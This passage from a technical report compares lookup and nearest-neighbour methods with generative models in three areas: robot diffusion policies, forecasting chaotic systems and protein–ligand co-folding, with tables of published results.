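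Real models trained on a lot of data deviate from the formula because computing it requires a record of every example, and a network can store only a limited number. He and colleagues illustrate this with points on the outline of a star. When they trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters on 20 points, it reproduced those points. The same network trained on 100,000 points produced new points all along the outline. A network with only about 146 parameters, trained on the same 100,000 points, produced roughly a hexagon instead of a star.

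Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, finds in four collections of images that as the training set grows, the share of generated images that copy a training image falls and the share of new ones rises. Larger networks keep copying at larger training set sizes, as we would expect if capacity is the limit. Around the transition from copying to producing new images, some models also generate images that match nothing in the training set but recur, as if the model had stored them. Some copying remains even at large scale. Pham and colleagues cite a finding that up to 2% of the images from models trained on enormous datasets were duplicates.

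Many diffusion models also receive an input, such as a text prompt or a camera image. The formula then covers only the training inputs. For a new input, the training objective doesn't require any particular output, so only experiments can show what the model does.

### A robot that replays its demonstrations

A *diffusion policy* is a diffusion model that controls a robot by generating its next stretch of motion from camera images. Developers typically train one on 50 to 200 human demonstrations, although the network often has over 100 million parameters. By the argument above, it has more than enough capacity to memorise every demonstration.

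He et al. trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They moved the cup to places between the training positions, through a central square they had left out of training, and out of one camera's view. They also added unfamiliar objects and replaced one camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

To test whether the robot was replaying a demonstration, they scored each motion by

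$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{motion},\ \text{closest demonstration})}{d(\text{closest demonstration},\ \text{second closest})},$$

where $d$ is the average distance between two paths. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the two demonstrations are 10 cm apart and the robot stays 1 cm from one of them, the score is 0.9.

The robot replayed a demonstration almost exactly in every kind of test. When the cup was between training positions, it reproduced one of the neighbouring motions rather than blending them. When the camera image was of a cat or a dog, it still carried out a motion from training. With distracting images, it tended to replay the same one or two demonstrations, much as a k-NN prediction becomes constant beyond the edge of the data.

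The score measures only recall, so a robot that replays the wrong demonstration and knocks the cup over also scores 1. He and colleagues do not claim that the replayed motions were correct. In this report's terms, these motions would be misapplied answers from a generative model.

#### Replacing the network with a table

If the diffusion policy is effectively a lookup table, an actual lookup table should perform as well. To test this, He and colleagues built one, the *Action Lookup Table* (ALT). A small network turns the camera images into an embedding, the system finds the most similar stored embedding, and the robot carries out the motion stored with it. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, the system flags the scene as unfamiliar and switches to a safe fallback.

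The experiment compared ALT with the diffusion policy and with a simpler lookup that compares images pixel by pixel. It used the familiar scenes and seven altered ones, which had new objects, different lighting or an irrelevant picture in place of one camera's view. The cup stayed where it had been in training, so the right motion was always among the stored ones.

| System | Task completed on the real robot, familiar scenes | Seven altered scenes | Time per decision |
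|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel lookup | 63.3% | 6 right, 1 wrong | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 5 right, 2 wrong | 2.65 s |
| ALT, threshold 0.75 | 100% | 5 right, 2 flagged | 0.009 s |
| ALT, threshold 0.90 | not reported | 7 flagged | 0.009 s |

In the altered scenes, "right" means that the system picked the correct demonstration, not that the robot grasped the cup. A version of ALT that also used the robot arm's position, with a threshold of 0.90, got two scenes right and flagged five.

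ALT matched the diffusion policy on familiar scenes, was about 300 times faster, and used 45.5 megabytes of memory instead of 5.3 gigabytes. Speed matters because the robot pauses while the diffusion policy computes. The pixel lookup picked the right demonstration for every familiar image but completed the task in only 63.3% of live runs, so the learned embedding probably accounts for much of ALT's success. This fits Khandelwal and colleagues' suggestion that, for text, learning which contexts are similar may be easier than predicting what comes next.

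With its threshold at 0.75, ALT correctly matched five of the seven scenes, including both that the diffusion policy failed, but flagged two that the other systems got right. At 0.90 it declined all seven. Flagging did prevent ALT from replaying a wrong motion in these tests, and the diffusion policy had no equivalent check. However, seven scenes are too few for a difference of one or two to show much about which system is more reliable.

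These conditions also favoured a lookup, because the scene's appearance changed but the correct motion did not. He and colleagues give no success rates for a cup in a new place, where no stored motion is exactly right. They also had to tune ALT carefully, and they tested it only on a small dataset. A diffusion policy trained on far more demonstrations might begin to produce new motions, as the network with 100,000 star points did, whereas ALT can only replay stored ones.

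### Forecasting by copying the past

Weather forecasters gave up on finding a past day like today, but the same idea works surprisingly well on simpler systems. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, forecast a series of measurements $x_1, \dots, x_L$ by finding the earlier stretch most like the latest one and copying what came next:

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \,\le\, L-D}\ \sum_{j=0}^{D-1}\big(x_{s-j} - x_{L-j}\big)^2, \qquad \hat x_{L+j} = x_{s^*+j},$$

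where $D$ is the length of the stretch to match. When the copying reaches the end of the series, it repeats the copied piece. This is a 1-NN predictor whose store is the recent history of the series itself.

They compared copying with six *foundation models* for forecasting, which are networks trained on huge collections of time series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. Most of the test series came from 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which small differences grow so fast that long forecasts eventually fail. Each method received 512 past values and had to forecast the next 300. Copying had a lower error than all six models, including DynaMix, which was trained specifically on chaotic systems. Copying also needed about a million times less computation than Chronos, the most accurate of the transformer models.

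Zhang and Gilpin also tested four more complex systems, two of them measured in the real world. The table gives the average absolute error over 50 steps.

| System | Copying | Best foundation model | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) | 0.394–0.567 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) | 0.723–0.873 |
| Connected electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) | 0.196–0.425 |
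| Simulated coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) | 0.070–0.961 |

Copying was clearly the best method on the circuits, tied for first on the oscillators and came third on turbulence. It also led on the heart recordings, but by a small margin compared with how much the errors varied between recordings. No foundation model did well on all four tasks.

#### Why copying works on these systems

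A chaotic system never repeats exactly, but it keeps returning close to states it has been in before. The longer the record, the closer the best match. Zhang and Gilpin show that the distance to the best match, and with it the error one step ahead, shrinks roughly as

$$L^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the set of states that the system visits. This is the same law as for the distance to a neighbour in a store with $d$ inputs. Halving the error takes 4 times as much history if $d$ is 2 and 32 times as much if $d$ is 5. The simulated systems have only three to six variables each, so a short record is enough. The atmosphere of a whole hemisphere has far more, and that is why a good match there could take $10^{30}$ years.

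The foundation models were also weak baselines on this kind of data. Zhang and Gilpin found that several of them soon stopped predicting the ups and downs and predicted an average instead. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, trace this to the models' training. If the next value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, a model trained to minimise squared error should predict 0, which never occurs. Chronos avoids this because it rounds each value to one of a fixed set and predicts the next one as a language model predicts a word, so it can output 1 or −1. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, instead uses a loss that favours middling forecasts and processes values in blocks of 16, which blurs fast oscillations. Both changes improved results on standard forecasting benchmarks but made forecasts of chaotic systems worse.

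Chronos, the most accurate transformer in this comparison, often forecasts by copying, so it is partly a lookup method too. Zhang and Gilpin connect this copying with *induction heads*, small circuits in language models that predict B after A when A was followed by B earlier in the text.

#### Copying a trend that has moved on

Chronos did better than copying when the histories were short. Zhang and Gilpin think this is because a short piece of a series often looks like a trend, which Chronos can continue but copying can't.

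Suppose a shop's monthly sales fall steadily: 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5. With $D = 2$, the latest stretch is 6, 5. The closest earlier stretch that the method allows is 8, 7, which was followed by 6 and 5. The method therefore forecasts 6 and 5 for the next two months. Sales appear to recover, although the trend points to 4 and 3. The method needs future values to resemble past ones in level as well as in pattern. Another match wouldn't help, because the method copies stored values and, like a k-NN average, can't forecast anything below the lowest one.

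A forecast could copy the changes instead of the values. Sales fell by 1 after 8, 7, so the forecast would be 4, which is right if the trend continues. Zhang and Gilpin leave this kind of extension to future work, and present copying as a test for foundation models rather than a replacement. They argue that a model that can't beat copying has probably not learned the physics of the system.

### Molecules unlike those in training

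A drug usually works by binding to a protein, and chemists want to know how the drug molecule, or *ligand*, sits in the protein's pocket. *Co-folding models* such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of the protein and ligand together. They are diffusion models trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally measured structures.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested whether these models still work far from their training data. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 structures that the archive released after the models' training data ended. For each one they looked for the most similar training structure, using

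$$\text{similarity} = \text{overlap of the two ligands} \times \text{share of the pocket that lines up},$$

on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap covers both shape and chemical features. If the ligands overlap by 80% but only half of the pocket lines up, the similarity is 40. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are within 2 ångströms of their true positions on average (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and the contacts between ligand and protein are also accurate.

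All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. A later paper, *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026), reports success rates on the 90 least similar ligands, those with a similarity of 0 to 20, of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for ESMFold2, 21.1% for Protenix and 15.6% for OpenDDE. *Pearl* (2025) reports 74.4% for AlphaFold 3 on the whole benchmark, but that figure counts the best of five attempts and uses a different definition of success. It is also high partly because three quarters of the ligands have a similarity above 50.

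The least similar cases are not inherently harder. Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the correct shape of each protein, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity. AlphaFold 3 modelled the protein pocket accurately in 92% of cases, and the models mostly go wrong in placing the ligand. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1. The extra structures moved many test cases into the more similar groups but made no clear difference to performance on those that remained unfamiliar.

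Some of the errors resemble those a lookup would make. In one example, all the models gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness, although the input specified the correct one, perhaps because the closest training ligand looked that way. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) cites cases in which a model leaves the ligand in its memorised place even after changes to the pocket that should prevent binding. Hasyim's own analysis of Boltz-2 found that the model had learned some realistic protein movements but too strongly favoured shapes close to its training data.

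*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* finds that co-folding models can accurately place ligands unlike those in their training data. In 489 structures, AlphaFold 3 put the ligand in the right area 92% of the time, compared with 80% for a docking program. All of these ligands bind to one protein, Mac1, so the result isn't evidence about unfamiliar proteins. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a system, IsoDDE, that got 50% right in the least similar group of Runs N' Poses, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. The earlier models' poor results are therefore not a fixed limit on generative models.

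#### Copying the closest known structure

Škrinjar and colleagues also tested a lookup method on a subset of the same benchmark. The method finds the most similar training structure, models the new protein on it, and places the new ligand so that the part it shares with the training ligand is in the same position. Physics-based adjustments then remove clashes.

Where a similar training structure existed, the lookup method came close to AlphaFold 3, especially when only the ligand's position was scored. It fell further behind on the stricter measure because the ligand's old position was applied to a slightly different pocket, and moving the ligand to avoid clashes disrupted its contacts with the protein. In the less similar groups, the lookup did about as well as the docking programs, whose accuracy was also poor when they used predicted proteins.

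Škrinjar and colleagues gave the lookup an advantage by using the true position of the new ligand, which would be unknown in practice, to find the most similar training structure. The results therefore show how well copying can work when the search always finds the right neighbour. For both the lookup and AlphaFold 3, they kept the best of 25 attempts.

A practical version has to find its own neighbours. *TEMPL* (Fülöp, Šícho and Dehaen, 2025) searches for stored proteins with sequences similar to the new protein's, picks the stored ligand that shares the largest piece with the new ligand, and generates 200 shapes for the new ligand with the shared piece held in place. It keeps the shape that overlaps best with the stored ligand.

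This method's accuracy depends heavily on how similar the query is to stored structures. On nearly 200 closely related ligands for two coronavirus proteins, with hundreds of similar structures in the store, the final version placed 70.8% correctly. On a broader test set it placed 22.1% correctly, compared with 38.2% for DiffDock, a diffusion model that places a ligand in a given protein. On PoseBusters, a set chosen to be harder, its accuracy fell to 8.9%, compared with 38% for DiffDock and 60% for the docking program AutoDock Vina. It was still right in 53.3% of the PoseBusters cases in which both the protein and the ligand were very similar to stored ones, but it was almost never right for unfamiliar proteins or ligands.

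This lookup is much less reliable than the generative model far from its data. It also never rejects a new protein for being too different from the stored ones. If none is close enough, the program loosens its limit until it finds one. Fülöp and colleagues intend the lookup as a baseline that more complex methods should beat.

#### How strongly a ligand binds

A related task is predicting binding strength. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) measured how familiar each protein was by counting the structures from its family in a public collection up to 2019. They then computed the correlation between predicted and measured strength for families of different sizes, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means the predictions are useless.

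The correlation for Nesso-1, a co-folding model, rose from about 0.1 for the least familiar protein families to about 0.5 for the most familiar ones. Similarity between the new ligand and known ligands made no such difference. This is compatible with Runs N' Poses, where the ligand's placement was the main difficulty, because that benchmark measured how ligands sit in their pockets, while this one compared their chemical structure. The tasks also differ, since a ligand's position depends on details of the fit, whereas much of the variation in binding strength between complexes is associated with the protein family.

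A lookup that predicted the average binding strength for the protein's family, ignoring the ligand, gave a correlation of 0.564 when the test cases were a random sample. The generative co-folding model reached 0.588 across all its cases, so on familiar proteins it was barely ahead of the family average.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues compared the co-folding models with two simpler methods on unfamiliar protein families, defined as those with five structures or fewer. Neither simpler method had examples from the test protein's family. One was k-NN on the ligands alone, and the other was a random forest that used the ligand's chemistry and the protein's overall composition.

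| Comparison on unfamiliar families | Random forest | Co-folding model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Nesso-1 | 0.411 | 0.324 | 0.087 (0.007 to 0.167) |
| With Boltz-2 | 0.505 | 0.308 | 0.197 (−0.018 to 0.405) |

The random forest was significantly better than Nesso-1 and possibly better than Boltz-2, which had results for only 189 cases. The k-NN lookup was indistinguishable from both co-folding models. This is the closest result to a tie far from the training data, but all the methods performed poorly, and none would be a safe basis for choosing a drug.

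A model can do poorly on unfamiliar proteins because its input lacks useful information, not only because it was trained on few similar examples. In a separate test of ligand placement, Boltz-2 succeeded on 2% of 50 unfamiliar targets and 66% of 50 familiar ones when given only the protein's own sequence. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also gave it the sequences of related proteins, its success rate rose to 46% on the unfamiliar targets and stayed at 66% on the familiar ones. Related sequences are far easier to collect than measured structures, and the model could use them without new training.

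#### Agreement as a reason to trust a prediction

Chemists can roughly judge which predictions to discard by counting the known structures in the protein's family, as Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues recommend. The similarity measure from Runs N' Poses would be more precise, but chemists can't compute it for a new prediction because it requires the ligand's true position.

Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, use the model's own outputs instead. A co-folding model starts from random noise, so running it 25 times gives 25 predictions. For each prediction $i$, they measure the distances $\delta_{i,1}, \delta_{i,2}, \delta_{i,3}$ to the three most similar of the others, and compute

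$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{i,\,m}\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\delta_{i,m}}{T}\right),$$

where the sum runs over all 75 distances and $T$ is 2 ångströms. If every prediction has neighbours at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 ångströms, the score is 0.8. If no two predictions are within 2 ångströms of each other, it is 0. This is a nearest-neighbour distance too, but it compares the outputs with one another, and the training data play no part.

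Averaged over seven models, the score for output consistency separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for the models' own confidence score. It also separated them better than three measures of similarity to the training data, including one that requires the true answer.

Checking whether repeated predictions agree works because, for about three quarters of the structures, the 25 predictions were either all correct or all wrong. When they were all correct, they differed from one another by 0.3 ångströms on average, and when they were all wrong, by 3.1. But even when all 25 predictions fell within half an ångström of one another, about 7% were wrong. The check doesn't work for lookups that always return the same answer to the same query, because all 25 runs would agree whether or not the answer was right.

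### Results by task and type of shift

The table lists the comparisons by how the queries differed from the stored or training examples. "Could abstain" refers only to abstention that the researchers built or tested, not to what might be possible.

| Task | How the queries differed | Which did better | Could abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cup | Hardly at all | Tie between ALT and the diffusion policy; pixel lookup worse | ALT only |
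| Grasping a cup | New objects, lighting or images, same correct motion | No clear winner | ALT only |
| Forecasting chaotic systems | System new to the models, but with a long record of its own past | Copying | Neither |
| Forecasting chaotic systems | Only a short record | Chronos | Neither |
| Placing a ligand | Similar structure in the store | AlphaFold 3, narrowly, against copying with an ideal search | Co-folding models, using agreement |
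| Placing a ligand | Harder set with many unfamiliar cases (PoseBusters) | DiffDock, by 38% to 8.9% for TEMPL | Neither |
| Predicting binding strength | Unfamiliar protein families | Tie between k-NN and the co-folding models; random forest ahead of Nesso-1 | Neither |
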